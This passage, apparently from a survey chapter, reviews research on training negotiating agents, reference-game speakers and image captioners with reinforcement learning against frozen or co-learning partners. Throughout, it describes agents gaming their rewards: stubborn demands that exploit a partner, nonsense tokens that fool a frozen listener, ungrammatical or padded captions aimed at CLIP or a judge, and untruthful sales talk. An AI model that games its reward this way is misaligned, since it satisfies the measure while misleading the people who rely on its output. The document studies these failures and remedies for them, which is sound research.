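If the frozen model's main fault is that it agrees too easily, a developer can replace it with a partner that doesn't. Chawla and colleagues did this in the game of books, hats and balls. They first trained an agent against the imitation model as usual, with its own score as the reward. They then used the resulting selfish agent as the training partner for a new one. They also ended any simulated conversation that reached 20 messages and gave both sides zero, so that an agent that refused to compromise with an equally stubborn partner earned nothing.

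For comparison, another partner, called a fair agent, was trained with a reward that fell as the gap between the two players' scores grew. The three agents in the table all had the selfish reward and differed only in their training partner. Each bargained with about 100 people, and failed negotiations count as zero.

| Training partner | Agent's score | Person's score | Negotiations without a deal |
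|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model | 5.6 | 4.7 | 19.8% |
| Fair agent | 5.2 | 4.6 | 24.4% |
| Selfish agent | 5.9 | 6.2 | 9.7% |

The agent trained with a selfish partner failed to reach a deal half as often as the imitation model. It took slightly less from each deal, 6.5 points instead of 7.0. The differences between the agents' own scores were not statistically significant, so the clear gains were in the number of deals and in what the human players received. The human players also rated this agent higher than the other two selfish agents.

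Giving the agent itself the fair reward also solved most of the problem. Agents with that reward failed to reach a deal in only 5% to 6% of negotiations, whichever partner they had trained with. However, they averaged 6.3 points per deal, compared with 6.8 for the selfish agents.

The experiment supports the view that the standard agent's stubbornness came from its partner, because all three agents in the table had the same reward and starting model. All six agents in the study had gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show whether any of them did better with people than plain imitation. The selfish partner had also moved away from the human data during its own training, so an agent that learns from it is one step further from human speech. The study did not measure language drift directly, but an agent that closes a deal in 90% of its conversations with people must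 be fairly easy to follow.

The researchers thought an agent should ideally train with a variety of partner personalities. They tried this, but training became unstable when the partner was not kept fixed, as Lewis and colleagues had also found.

### Learning from recorded conversations instead

A developer can also train an agent without a simulated partner by using *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from conversations that people have already had. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) used this method in *CHAI* to train a seller for a bargaining task based on 6,682 advertisements from the website Craigslist, each with conversations in which people played buyer and seller. The seller's reward was 10 times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, or −20 if the negotiation ended in a rejection.

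A language model, GPT-2, learns from the recorded conversations to write plausible replies. A second network, called a critic, learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after reply a in situation s. When the buyer writes something, the language model drafts five replies, the system adds five possible prices, and the critic scores all 25 combinations. The system then picks one at random, with higher-scoring combinations more likely. The agent can send only replies drafted by the language model, which keeps its English close to the human data. No partner learns alongside the agent, so the two can't develop a private code.

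Exploitation can still enter through the critic. In ordinary Q-learning, the critic's training target for a reply is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best next reply a′ in the next situation s′. The maximum runs over every possible reply, including nonsense that never occurs in the recordings. The critic's estimates for such text are essentially guesses, and the maximum picks out the ones that are too high. Even among plausible replies there is some bias. If five replies are equally good and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-looking reply will seem 1.16 points better than it really is. Verma and colleagues reduced the problem by taking the maximum only over replies that the language model had drafted. In one version they also added a penalty on high values for replies that are absent from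 the data.

They tested the seller against five programmed or trained buyers. The table shows averages across the five buyers, with revenue as a fraction of the list price and failed sales counted as zero.

| Seller | Negotiations that ended in a sale | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, with the penalty | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| Language model without the critic | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| Imitation agent built with the method of Lewis and colleagues | 43.2% | 0.28 |
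| Reinforcement-trained agent built with the method of Lewis and colleagues | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| Older system trained for price against a simulated buyer | 42.4% | 0.42 |
| Older system trained for long conversations | 80.4% | 0.66 |

The older system chooses a type of move, such as an offer, and then retrieves a suitable sentence. Its price-trained version sold at the full list price every time to two of the five buyers and made almost no sales to the other three. An average over the five would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to report results for each held-out partner separately. CHAI's results varied less from buyer to buyer. It made a clearly higher share of sales than the best older version, but the difference in revenue could easily be due to chance. CHAI also needed far fewer hand-written categories and rules for this task than the older system did.

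Sixteen people also bargained twice with each of three sellers and rated the conversations on a five-point scale. They gave CHAI 3.9 for coherence, the language model without the critic 2.7 and the older price-trained system 2.5. CHAI and the language model scored about the same for fluency, 4.3 and 4.1, as expected when the same kind of model writes the sentences. These ratings measure people's impressions, while the sales and revenue figures all come from simulated buyers. CHAI was trained without a simulator, but those figures still depend on how closely the simulated buyers resemble people. Verma and colleagues also warn that nothing in the reward makes the seller truthful, so a fluent and coherent answer about the condition of a used phone may still be invented.

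## Training a speaker against frozen listeners, one or many

The negotiating agents got their frozen partner to concede by repeating the same demand. A frozen listener in a reference game only picks a picture, so it has nothing to concede. The usual view, as in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), is that a fixed listener largely prevents drift in word meanings, although a speaker may still exploit statistical anomalies in the listener's behaviour. Tests with people suggest that this exploitation matters a good deal.

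### The same speakers with a joint and a frozen listener

Lazaridou and colleagues trained the same four speakers twice in the Abstract Scenes game, once with a listener trained jointly with the speaker and once with the frozen listener that had learned from human captions, and tested both versions with people. All four speakers started from a model that had learned to caption single pictures, but they differed in what the reward could change.

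Two of them use the reward to change the captioning model itself. The fine-tuned speaker adjusts the model's parameters to raise the reward, with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its word probabilities and those of the original model. Its input doesn't include the other picture, so the distractors affect its training only through the reward. The multi-task speaker trains on the reward and on human captions at the same time, with the captions weighted at one tenth.

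The remaining two are rerankers, which leave the captioning model as it was. The model drafts 20 captions of the target, and a separate set of parameters, trained on the reward, picks one. The simple reranker scores each draft directly against the two pictures. The noisy-channel reranker picks draft s with a probability proportional to

p(t | s, u) × p(s | uₜ)

where u stands for the two pictures, t for the position of the target and uₜ for the target picture. The left factor is the reranker's own estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading s, and the right factor is the probability of s under the captioning model. Suppose the captioning model gives "Jenny has a hat" a probability of 0.5 and "Jenny has a ball" a probability of 0.3. Both pictures show the hat, but only the target shows the ball, so the reranker estimates the listener's chances at 0.5 and 0.95. The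 products are 0.25 and 0.285, and the reranker favours the ball.

| Speaker | Success with people after joint training | Success with people after training with the frozen listener | Change with people | Change with the frozen listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with the penalty | 69% | 75% | +6 | +4 |
| Multi-task | 71% | 68% | −3 | +9 |
| Simple reranker | 81% | 86% | +5 | +12 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 86% | 87% | +1 | +4 |

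If each human score rests on 400 judgements, none of the changes in people's success exceeds its margin of error. The gains of the fine-tuned speaker and the simple reranker come close to their margins of error, which are 6.2 and 5.1 points. The other two changes are well within theirs. Averaged over the four speakers, people's success rose by just over 2 points, with a margin of error of almost 3.

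Success with the frozen listener rose by 7 points on average, about three times as much. The problem is clearest with the multi-task speaker. After joint training, it scored 71% both with people and with the frozen listener, which it had not trained with. After training against that listener, it scored 80% with the listener and 68% with people, a gap far too large to be chance. Lazaridou and colleagues write that the frozen listener improved the weaker speakers, but this is true of only one of the two.

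Which part of the speaker the reward could change mattered more than the choice of listener. The original captioning model, with no reward training, scored 78% with people. Both speakers whose captioning model the reward changed scored lower, whichever listener they trained with. The rerankers trained with the frozen listener beat the original model by 8 and 9 points, more than the margin of error. A reranker can only choose among captions drafted by the unchanged model, so it cannot invent a phrase. Because reranking depends on those drafts, Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a general language model, whose drafts may not fit the pictures.

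They did not retrain the speaker that had learned a code from scratch, whose messages people struggled to understand. This is the failure that freezing the listener is best suited to prevent, because a listener that already knows English and never changes cannot learn an arbitrary code.

### How a speaker fools a frozen listener

A speaker trained with a frozen listener can still end up with messages that look like an arbitrary code. In the shapes game, Wang and colleagues trained a speaker with a vocabulary of 51,000 tokens that almost always succeeded with its frozen listener but did hardly better than guessing with new listeners. The two could not have developed a code together, because the listener never adapted. Instead, the speaker had found messages that this listener happened to interpret in a useful way.

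The listener turns each picture i into a list of numbers f(i) and the message u into a list g(u) of the same length. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score for each picture, and the listener converts the scores into probabilities:

L(t | u) = exp(f(iₜ) · g(u)) / Σₖ exp(f(iₖ) · g(u))

The speaker's training minimises −log L(t | u), so it moves towards any message that gives the target a high probability.

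The listener had learned only from descriptions of coloured shapes, which use 15 different tokens, so the numbers representing the other tokens, almost 51,000 of them, kept their random starting values. These tokens still produce scores for the pictures. If an unfamiliar token gives the three pictures scores of 4, 1 and 0, the listener assigns the first picture a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + e + 1) = 94%. The listener would be uncertain only if the scores were nearly equal, and nothing in its training taught it to score unfamiliar tokens that way. A new listener has different random values for the same tokens, so the message gives it no information about which picture is meant.

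A small vocabulary gives the speaker much less to exploit, but the speaker limited to the 15 shape tokens still did 19 points worse with a new listener than with its own.

Wang and colleagues traced the failure to poor calibration. They measured each listener's uncertainty by its entropy, −Σ p log p, which is 0 when the listener is certain and log 3 ≈ 1.10 when it gives all three pictures equal probability. In the example above it is 0.27. A well-calibrated listener would have entropy near 0 for a true caption and near 1.10 for nonsense. The single listener's entropy was very low even for messages that contained no shape tokens.

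Those nonsense messages came from the speaker trained against a single listener, so they were already selected for making such a listener overconfident. Random nonsense might have produced less extreme results, but the test is reasonable for this purpose because the messages that matter in training are the ones a speaker would find.

### Averaging listeners that learned separately

The proposed remedy is an ensemble, whose members agree about familiar messages and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The procedure has five steps.

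1. Train n listeners, each from a different random start and on a different part of the data. In the experiment, each had to pick the right picture in at least 92% of games.
2. Train further listeners in the same way and keep them out of the speaker's training, for use in the final test.
3. Freeze the n listeners. For each message the speaker writes, collect every listener's probabilities and average them:

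   L̄(t | u) = (1/n) Σⱼ Lʲ(t | u)

4. Update the speaker to minimise −log L̄(t | u).
5. Test the speaker on new games with the listeners from step 2.

Suppose one listener in an ensemble of 30 gives the target a probability of 98% after a nonsense token, while the other 29 react to the token in unrelated ways and give the target one third on average. The ensemble's probability is then (0.98 + 29 × 0.333)/30 = 35%, hardly better than guessing. After a true description such as "red circle", every listener might give the target 92%. A speaker trained with the ensemble therefore gains far more from the true description.

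A larger vocabulary requires more listeners. Suppose each meaningless token makes every listener confident about one of the three pictures, independently and at random. About 17,000 of 51,000 such tokens would make a single listener choose the target. A token would have a one in 59,049 chance of making all ten listeners in an ensemble choose the target, so on average fewer than one token would work. But the speaker in the experiment could write up to ten tokens, which gave it many more combinations to try.

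Wang and colleagues compared ensembles of 1, 10, 20 and 30 listeners, with ten training runs for each size. As the ensemble grew, the performance gap between the listeners used in training and the held-out ones closed, and the speaker still did well on new games. With 30 listeners, the share of its tokens that came from the shape vocabulary rose from 1% to 48%.

About half of its tokens therefore still had nothing to do with shapes. The speaker also tended to repeat the relevant tokens, and the measure doesn't account for whether they fit the picture, so "red green shape" counts as fully relevant even when the target is simply red. A comparison of word meanings gave weaker support. Measured with a standard set of word vectors, the average distance between messages and true captions was 10.4 for the ensemble's speaker and 13.0 for the single listener's, but the spreads were large, at about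 2.4 and 3.6. For the first word alone, the distances were nearly equal, at 8.5 and 8.7.

They also tried replacing the ensemble with dropout, which takes less compute. Dropout switches off a random part of a neural network, here 10% of its units, so running one listener many times gives slightly different answers that can be averaged. This did not make the listener less confident about nonsense or help the speaker with held-out listeners, and higher dropout rates made no difference. A likely reason is that all the copies share the same trained parameters and the same random values for unfamiliar tokens, whereas separately trained listeners each have their own.

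No people took part in these experiments. The held-out listeners had the same design as the training listeners and learned from the same kind of artificial data, so they may share habits that people lack. The study is good evidence that averaging protects a speaker from the quirks of one listener's training, but it doesn't show how many people would understand a message in which half the words are irrelevant.

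### Captioners trained against a frozen image-text model

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, can serve as a general-purpose listener for photographs. It was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts to recognise which text belongs to which image. Given a caption and several images, it scores how well the caption matches each image and picks the one with the highest score. A developer can therefore use it to train a captioner on photographs that have no captions.

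CLIP can differ sharply from people even before any reward training. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) used an existing captioner, ClipCap, to describe video frames. The listener had to find the right frame among ten from the same scene. The researchers chose 1,044 cases so that CLIP succeeded with exactly half of ClipCap's captions.

| Listener | With ClipCap's captions | With captions written by people |
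|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.0% | 16.3% |
| People | 12.8% | 54.3% |

People did barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. The captions were in plain English, but most were only vaguely related to the frame. ClipCap was not given the other nine frames, so it could not target the differences between them. Both systems use CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, which may have given them something in common that people lack. The result covers one data set and one pair of models, but it is a reason to avoid building a frozen listener from the same components as the speaker.

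Training a captioner with CLIP as the reward can also make its captions ungrammatical. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, first trained a captioner to imitate human captions, then rewarded it with CLIP's score for how well the caption matched the image. One of the resulting captions, for a photograph of an airport, ended in "motion position area motionn". CLIP had not been trained to distinguish a proper sentence from a string of relevant words.

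To fix this, the researchers made broken captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human ones. They then trained a small addition to CLIP to estimate the probability g that a caption is grammatical, and changed the reward to 2 × (match score) + g. The table compares the captioners on CIDEr, a standard score of similarity to human captions, and on how often CLIP ranked the right image first.

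| Captions | Similarity to human captions | CLIP ranked the right image first |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CLIP reward | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP reward with the grammar term | 71.0 | 35.8% |
| Written by people | – | 29.5% |

The grammar term restored much of the lost similarity but removed some of the gain with CLIP. The retrieval scores are weak evidence of how well people would understand the messages, because CLIP supplied both the reward and the test.

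In the human evaluation, ten people judged which of two captions was better, with 50 pairs for each comparison. They preferred the repaired captioner to one trained to maximise CIDEr by 51.0% to 30.8%. They also preferred it to one trained by plain imitation, by 49.0% to 41.8%, but that 7-point difference is within the margin of error of about 8 points. Cho and colleagues call the preference strong in both cases, but only the comparison with the CIDEr captioner clearly supports this. The test did not measure understanding, because people did not have to find an image from the captions.

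A later method trains the reward model on the exploits. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) describes a version of CLIP trained to reject bad captions, including captions that stop too early and those produced by captioners trained on CLIP-style rewards. A developer has to find an exploit before the reward model can learn to reject it.

### When a frozen listener helped people

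Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, obtained a better result with people. They started from ClipCap and made CLIP pick the target from 100 images, the other 99 chosen at random. The reward for caption c and target image i was

R = log [ exp(match(c, i)) / Σ exp(match(c, i′)) ]

where the sum runs over all 100 images. A caption that fits many images equally well earns little, so the reward favours details that set the target apart. Only ClipCap's language components changed, and training used no human captions.

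The researchers then gave people a caption and a set of ten similar images, using 500 sets for each kind of caption. The images and original captions came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images and their accompanying text.

| Captions | CLIP, 100 random images | People, ten similar images |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 81.6% | 42.8% |
| ClipCap before the reward | 82.5% | 36.2% |
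| ClipCap after the reward | 94.4% | 47.6% |

The 11-point gain with people is well outside the margin of about 6 points, but the trained captioner's 5-point lead over the human-written text is within it, at least if the judgements are independent. The comparison with human-written text also favours the captioner, because people wrote that text to accompany a web page, and much of it makes little sense elsewhere. One such caption read "digital art selected for the #", while the trained captioner mentioned a boy in a pond.

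Training moved ClipCap away from the human data, which is partly why people understood it better. Its CIDEr score fell from 87 to 55 on Conceptual Captions but rose from 37 to 53 on COCO, whose captions plainly describe photographs. Adjectives typical of the original web text included "new", "other" and "musical", while those typical of the trained captioner were mostly colours. A measure of distance from the training data would have counted these changes as language drift.

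The reward did not require captions to be true. The captioner wrongly described one cartoon avatar as a bird, but it also mentioned a pink nose, and the person found the right image. This was scored as a success, though the caption would mislead a reader who could not see the images.

Dessì and colleagues noticed no repetition or broken grammar, which they attribute to starting from models that already wrote fluently. But the captioner that produced "motionn" had also begun with imitation, so a fluent start may not be enough. ClipCap may have stayed fluent because its language component, GPT-2, had learned from far more text than just image captions, or because its tuning used a very small learning rate of 10⁻⁷. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

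Harder training games did not help reliably. When the researchers replaced some of the random distractors with images similar to the target, CLIP's success rate on a different collection fell slightly, from 83.6% to 82.3% with five replaced and 82.0% with ten. They suspect that the captioner had begun to overfit to CLIP's quirks and suggest alternating between several retrieval models during training, which would apply the idea behind the ensemble to photographs.

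### Longer messages as an exploit

Rewarding a speaker only for success tends to make its messages longer, because a frozen listener does not tire of reading and extra detail may help it without lowering the speaker's reward.

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a captioner with a language model as the listener. The listener answered multiple-choice questions about an image using only the caption, and the captioner's reward was the share of questions the listener answered correctly. To make sure the answers depended on the caption, the researchers kept only questions that a vision model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. They also shuffled the answer options and averaged over several attempts, because the language model favoured options in certain positions.

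They compared this with asking another model to judge the caption's quality. One judge favoured short captions, and the captioner's output shrank to just ":description". A judge that favoured long captions led the captioner to pad its text with passages that had little to do with the image. On tests where a language model answers questions from captions, the original captioner averaged 39.9%, the captioners trained with judges scored 38.4% and 42.5%, and the one trained with questions scored 48.3%. However, the model that answered the test questions was a fine-tuned version of the training listener, so the tests were not an independent check.

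The question-based reward also encouraged longer captions. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) extended the method to video and found that, without a limit, captions kept growing during training until over 30% were so long that the system cut them off. They added a brevity reward that is 1 up to 2,048 tokens and then falls linearly to 0 at 3,072.

Even with this term, the captions covered more but were less accurate on the benchmark. On one set of videos, recall, the share of the reference content that the caption mentions, rose from 33.4% to 45.4%. Precision, the share of the caption's statements that agree with the reference, fell from 89.4% to 82.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the fall to true details that the references leave out and part to occasional inventions. The questions can penalise an invented detail only if one of them is about it. Models also did the scoring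 here, so the results do not show how useful these very long captions would be to a person.

Tests with people have examined speakers trained to be brief as well as understood. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a speaker in simulated games that repeatedly used the same four images. At each turn the speaker drafted four descriptions and a listener model guessed an image from each. Training updated only the speaker and favoured its shortest successful draft over every draft that was longer or led to a wrong guess.

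With people as listeners, the speaker's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by 16%. A speaker trained for success alone was more accurate but used far more words. Its messages grew 7% longer over the game, and by the end people responded to it more slowly. Rewarding brevity alone made messages short and unsuccessful. The shorter descriptions rely on conventions, but each person helps form them and sees the right answer after every guess, whereas a new listener has no such help with a private code built up during training.

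Wright and Suhr shortened the speaker's descriptions by changing what the frozen listener predicts. They trained a listener on 16,982 recordings of people's eye movements while they heard a description and searched a photograph for the object. For each word, this listener predicts where a person would look next. On held-out recordings, 84.4% of its predicted paths ended on the right object. One of their rewards credits the decision to stop and the words up to the point where the predicted gaze first lands on the object, but not any words between that point and stopping.

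Speakers trained with the gaze listener led people to the right object up to 80.0% of the time, compared with 75.2% before training, and shortened their average description from 15.4 words to as few as 4.0. If each speaker's success rate is based on 800 descriptions, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the gain is probably real but small. The largest gains came from rewarding a listener's final choice, but those speakers wrote longer descriptions. The gaze listener is still a frozen model that makes errors, but its training data record how people process a description as well as which object they choose.

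### Rewarding the difference between two listeners

A speaker can also learn from the differences between listeners. Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022), in *Know your audience*, based their method, listener subtraction, on the party game Dixit, in which the player giving a clue scores if some, but not all, of the others identify the picture. Two frozen listeners try to find the target among four images, and the speaker's reward is 1 if only the intended listener succeeds, −1 if only the other one does, and 0 otherwise.

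Both listeners were copies of the same image-text model, but one saw altered images. The speaker received no instructions about the alteration and had to discover it from the reward.

| What the other listener saw | What the speaker learned to do |
|---|---|
| Only the top right quarter of the image | Name the object in the bottom left |
| A blurred image | Name the object and use fewer colour words |
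| A greyscale image | Name colours and leave out the object |

With the greyscale listener, for example, the speaker's description of a yellow jacket with a black hood shrank to "yellow". On ordinary photographs, the speaker replaced captions about people and bicycles with phrases such as "red and white".

With the photographs, both listeners were far less accurate at the end of training than at the start, because colour alone often fails to identify a photograph. This reward can rise even when the intended listener understands less. In an invented example, suppose training lowers the intended listener's accuracy from 90% to 55% and the other's from 88% to 30%. The average reward still rises from 0.02 to 0.25.

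The speaker's phrases remained ordinary English, and an independent language model detected little loss of fluency.

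## Training with several partners that also learn

A partner that keeps learning can learn to resist a speaker's tricks, which a frozen listener can't, but it can also develop a private code with the speaker. Three research teams have trained groups of agents instead of a single pair, all starting with models that imitate people. Only Agarwal and colleagues gave an agent several partners that learned alongside it, hoping that no private code would work with all of them. Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents separately, each with one learning partner, and then merged them. Gupta and colleagues trained agents with a growing collection of stored copies of past agents, which no longer learned.

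### One question bot and three answer bots

Agarwal and colleagues used the visual dialogue game, in which a question bot that cannot see a photograph asks an answer bot about it. They reasoned that people keep to a common language because having a private language for each acquaintance would be very inefficient. They called their method community regularization.

1. Train a question bot and an answer bot to imitate recorded human conversations, for 15 passes through about 82,000 of them.
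2. Make two extra copies of one bot, which gives one question bot with three answer bots, or the reverse.
3. For each batch of photographs, pick one of the three copies at random. It holds a ten-round conversation about each photograph with the lone bot.
4. Update the two bots that took part, using REINFORCE, the method from the negotiation experiments.
5. Continue for ten passes through the data, gradually replacing supervised rounds with reinforcement learning.

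Sixty-one people then compared conversations from four systems about 102 photographs. They ranked the systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on each quality. The table shows the average ranks.

| Quality | Imitation only | Single pair | One question bot, three answer bots | Three question bots, one answer bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
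| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

The single pair did much worse than the others on every quality. Its average rank of 3.57 means it came last in at least 57% of the rankings. The two groups and the imitation model mostly ranked too closely to tell apart. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that community regularization can remove any loss of intelligibility that reinforcement learning causes.

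That conclusion is too strong for these data. Ranks are relative, so a poor conversation can rank second if two others are worse. The judges also did not have to use the conversation to identify the photograph, so the rankings reflect only their impressions.

The automatic test from the earlier visual dialogue experiments, which records where the answer bot ranks the human answer among 100, gave similar results.

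| Training of the answer bot | Average rank of the human answer | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.32 | 0.610 |
| Single pair | 7.10 | 0.459 |
| One question bot, three answer bots | 5.50 | 0.601 |
| Three question bots, one answer bot | 5.56 | 0.590 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the human answer's rank, so it is 1 if that answer always comes first. The groups recovered nearly all of what the single pair had lost. The share of human answers in the top ten stayed between 72.3% and 72.7% for all four systems, so the loss was mostly in how the top answers were ordered.

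Training in groups did not hurt task performance. After imitation alone, the question bot's guesses at the photograph got worse with each round of conversation. After reinforcement learning, they stayed stable over the ten rounds, both in the groups and in the single pair.

### Did the group help, or only slow the drift?

All the bots in a group start as copies of the same two imitation models. Each of the three copies learns from only about a third of the batches, and these fewer updates could reduce drift even if training with several partners has no effect.

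The rankings count against the simplest version of this objection, that the number of updates alone determines drift. The lone question bot learned from every batch, as often as the question bot in the single pair, yet its questions ranked better for grammar (2.24 against 3.67, where lower is better). The lone answer bot's answers also ranked better than the single pair's (1.98 against 3.75).

But the lone bots had partners that changed slowly, and that may be enough to delay a private code. Take the earlier invented example of an ambiguous description, in which a speaker can use "with" for the darker picture and "wearing" for the lighter one. Suppose the speaker follows this private rule with probability ½ + *s* and the listener with probability ½ + *l*. In ambiguous rounds they succeed with probability

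½ + 2*sl*

If both learn by following the gradient, *s* grows at a rate of 2*l* and *l* at a rate of 2*s*, so a small shared bias grows exponentially, as e²ᵗ. If the speaker instead plays with three listeners, each of which learns in a third of the games, the speaker's bias still grows at twice the listeners' average bias, but that average grows only a third as fast, at 2*s*/3. The exponential growth rate falls from 2 to 2/√3, so the private rule takes roughly √3 ≈ 1.7 times as long to form. With *m* listeners it takes about √*m* times as long.

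In this model, starting a group from one set of weights only delays the private rule. Groups and single pairs that train for the same time, as they did in this experiment, would therefore look different even if both would eventually reach the same result. Listeners with different starting biases would help more than three copies of one model, which share the same bias, because different biases would partly cancel and leave the speaker little to build on at first.

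Two comparisons could settle the matter, but Agarwal and colleagues ran neither. One is a single pair in which one bot learns from only every third batch. The other is a group that trains until each copy has had as many updates as a bot in the single pair.

The efficiency argument also has a gap. Although a private language for each partner is inefficient for people, a network may have enough capacity for three. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) mentions earlier work in which larger populations had less similar languages because listeners adapted to each speaker's language.

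### Fifty pairs merged into one listener

Agents that start from different random parameters and never interact are more likely to develop different quirks. Sullivan and Koller found that even language models with the same starting parameters became less legible to one another when trained separately on the same task. In the question-and-answer groups, by contrast, the three copies all learned from the same single bot, which tended to make them more alike.

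Lowe and colleagues trained 50 agents to play the game in which a listener has to pick one photograph out of ten, and then merged the agents.

1. Train each agent from its own random start. Use the same human captions for all of them, and alternate supervised updates with self-play.
2. Train a new network, the student, to reproduce the predictions of all 50. This step is called distillation.
3. Alternatively, keep all 50 and take a majority vote in each game.

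The 50 agents often disagreed about which photograph a message described, although all had learned from the same 10,000 captions. Their scores varied when they played with one another and were slightly higher when they played with their own partners.

With both 1,000 and 10,000 captions, the student understood human captions better than a listener from a single pair, which did better than one trained by imitation alone. The majority vote did significantly better than the student, but it requires running 50 networks for every message. Lowe and colleagues take its lead as a sign that distillation could be improved.

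Merging removes mistakes that differ between agents, but it can't supply a meaning that none of them had reason to learn. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 50 listeners picks the right photograph out of ten 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other nine. The right photograph gets about 20 votes and each of the others gets three or four, so the vote is almost always right. But if the human data don't settle which of three objects a word means, each object gets about 17 votes, and the vote is no better than one listener.

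Mistakes that the agents share also remain, and agents that learn from the same captions are likely to share some. Lowe and colleagues tested only the listener's side of the game, on recorded captions, with no people playing. Their 50 agents never trained with one another, so the method is closer to the ensemble of frozen listeners than to a community. Unlike the frozen listeners, though, each of these listeners had also gone through self-play with its own partner.

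### Why a fixed group loses its variety

Gupta and colleagues argue that a static population, which keeps the same members throughout training, gradually loses its variety. The members differ at first because they have different random starting points. Each one earns more reward when the others understand it, so each update moves it towards their usage, and no part of the reward favours staying different. With enough capacity and training time, all the members settle on the same convention, and an agent that then trains with ten of them learns no more than it would from one.

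Their remedy is to store old agents. Each round of training changes the speaker and listener slightly, and copies of both go into a buffer, where they stop learning. The buffer holds recent and earlier versions, starting with the models trained only to imitate people. A new agent has to be understood by every agent in the buffer.

They call the agent that trains with the whole buffer a meta-agent. There are two, a meta-speaker and a meta-listener.

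1. Train a speaker and a listener on 5,000 human captions.
2. Add a copy of each to the buffer.
3. For 60 steps, train the meta-speaker with every listener in the buffer and the meta-listener with every speaker.
4. For 80 steps, train the latest speaker with the meta-listener and the latest listener with the meta-speaker.
5. For 25 steps, train the latest speaker and listener on the human captions again.
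6. Go back to step 2 until the meta-agents stop improving.
7. Train the meta-agents on the human captions one last time before testing them.

The buffer holds up to 200 speakers and 200 listeners. Once it is full, reservoir sampling keeps a random selection in which every past agent has an equal chance of remaining. After 400 rounds of training, for example, the original imitation model would have a one-half chance of still being in the buffer. A developer who wants to guarantee a link to human usage could keep that model permanently.

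Step 3 uses an algorithm called MAML, for model-agnostic meta-learning. For each listener L in the buffer, the meta-speaker, with parameters ϑ, takes a trial step that suits L on one set of images:

ϑ_L = ϑ − α ∇J_L(ϑ)

Here J_L is the training loss when L is the partner, and α is a small step size. The algorithm then measures each adapted speaker's loss on different images and changes ϑ to reduce the sum over all listeners, Σ J_L(ϑ_L). The resulting speaker can adapt to any partner in the buffer with one small step. A simpler method would reduce the average loss directly, without the trial step. Gupta and colleagues also tried two methods related to MAML that need less computation. These performed about as well, so the details of the meta-learning algorithm seem to matter little.

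### How close the speakers stayed to human captions

In the image game, the listener chooses among ten photographs, so random guessing succeeds 10% of the time. Speakers and listeners have a vocabulary of 100 words. Gupta and colleagues compared their method with five others, giving every method the same 5,000 captions. They scored the messages with BLEU, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a human reference.

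| Method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 24.2 |
| Static population with meta-learning | 25.4 |
| Seeded iterated learning, the method of Lu and colleagues | 25.6 |
| Single pair, alternating self-play and supervised updates | 26.1 |
| Population whose members are sometimes reset to the imitation model | 28.4 |
| Growing buffer with meta-learning | 29.3 |

Each score is an average over three training runs, with a spread of 0.5 or less, so the growing buffer's lead over the single pair is clear. The growing buffer's captions were also longer, at 68% of the length of human captions compared with 62% for the single pair, and had more distinct words.

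However, the BLEU score for a whole collection can be high even when some messages are obviously broken. The population with resets came second, but one of its captions described a boy as "sitting bed and bed and bed", and another ended in a repeated "road car".

In a second game, the speaker describes English sentences in German. The growing buffer scored 25.2 BLEU and the imitation model 20.8. But the imitation model reached 24.6 when it chose each word at random from its 40 most probable candidates instead of always taking the most probable one. The growing buffer still scored higher without this change, but most of its apparent gain could also be had by changing only how the imitation model chose words. There is no such comparison for the image game.

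### Which parts of the method mattered

Gupta and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time and measured success in the image game. When new agents trained with a random member of the buffer instead of the meta-agent, performance fell and training became less stable. Performance fell further when the meta-agent started from scratch in every round. Replacing the separate supervised phases with a penalty for moving away from the imitation model gave results close to those of the full method. The method therefore seems to work with human data used in either way, but every version they tested used human data.

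They also tested whether the speakers in the buffer stay varied. As training went on, the meta-listener's success varied increasingly from speaker to speaker, and the gap between the best and worst speakers widened. They interpreted this as growing diversity. This evidence is indirect, because a few weak speakers would also widen the gap even if all the others talked alike.

The cross-play results are more convincing. The growing buffer produced the nearly even matrix described earlier, while the static population produced the one with a strong diagonal. Across five runs of the growing-buffer method, agents from different runs understood each other almost as well as they understood their own partners. All the runs started from human captions, so their shared convention is probably close to English, though it may also include habits specific to that caption collection.

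The growing-buffer agents trained on COCO, a collection of photographs, and scored 70.2% on images from another collection, Flickr8k. The imitation model scored 59.7% when it also trained on COCO, and 65.3% even when it trained on Flickr8k itself.

### Games with people

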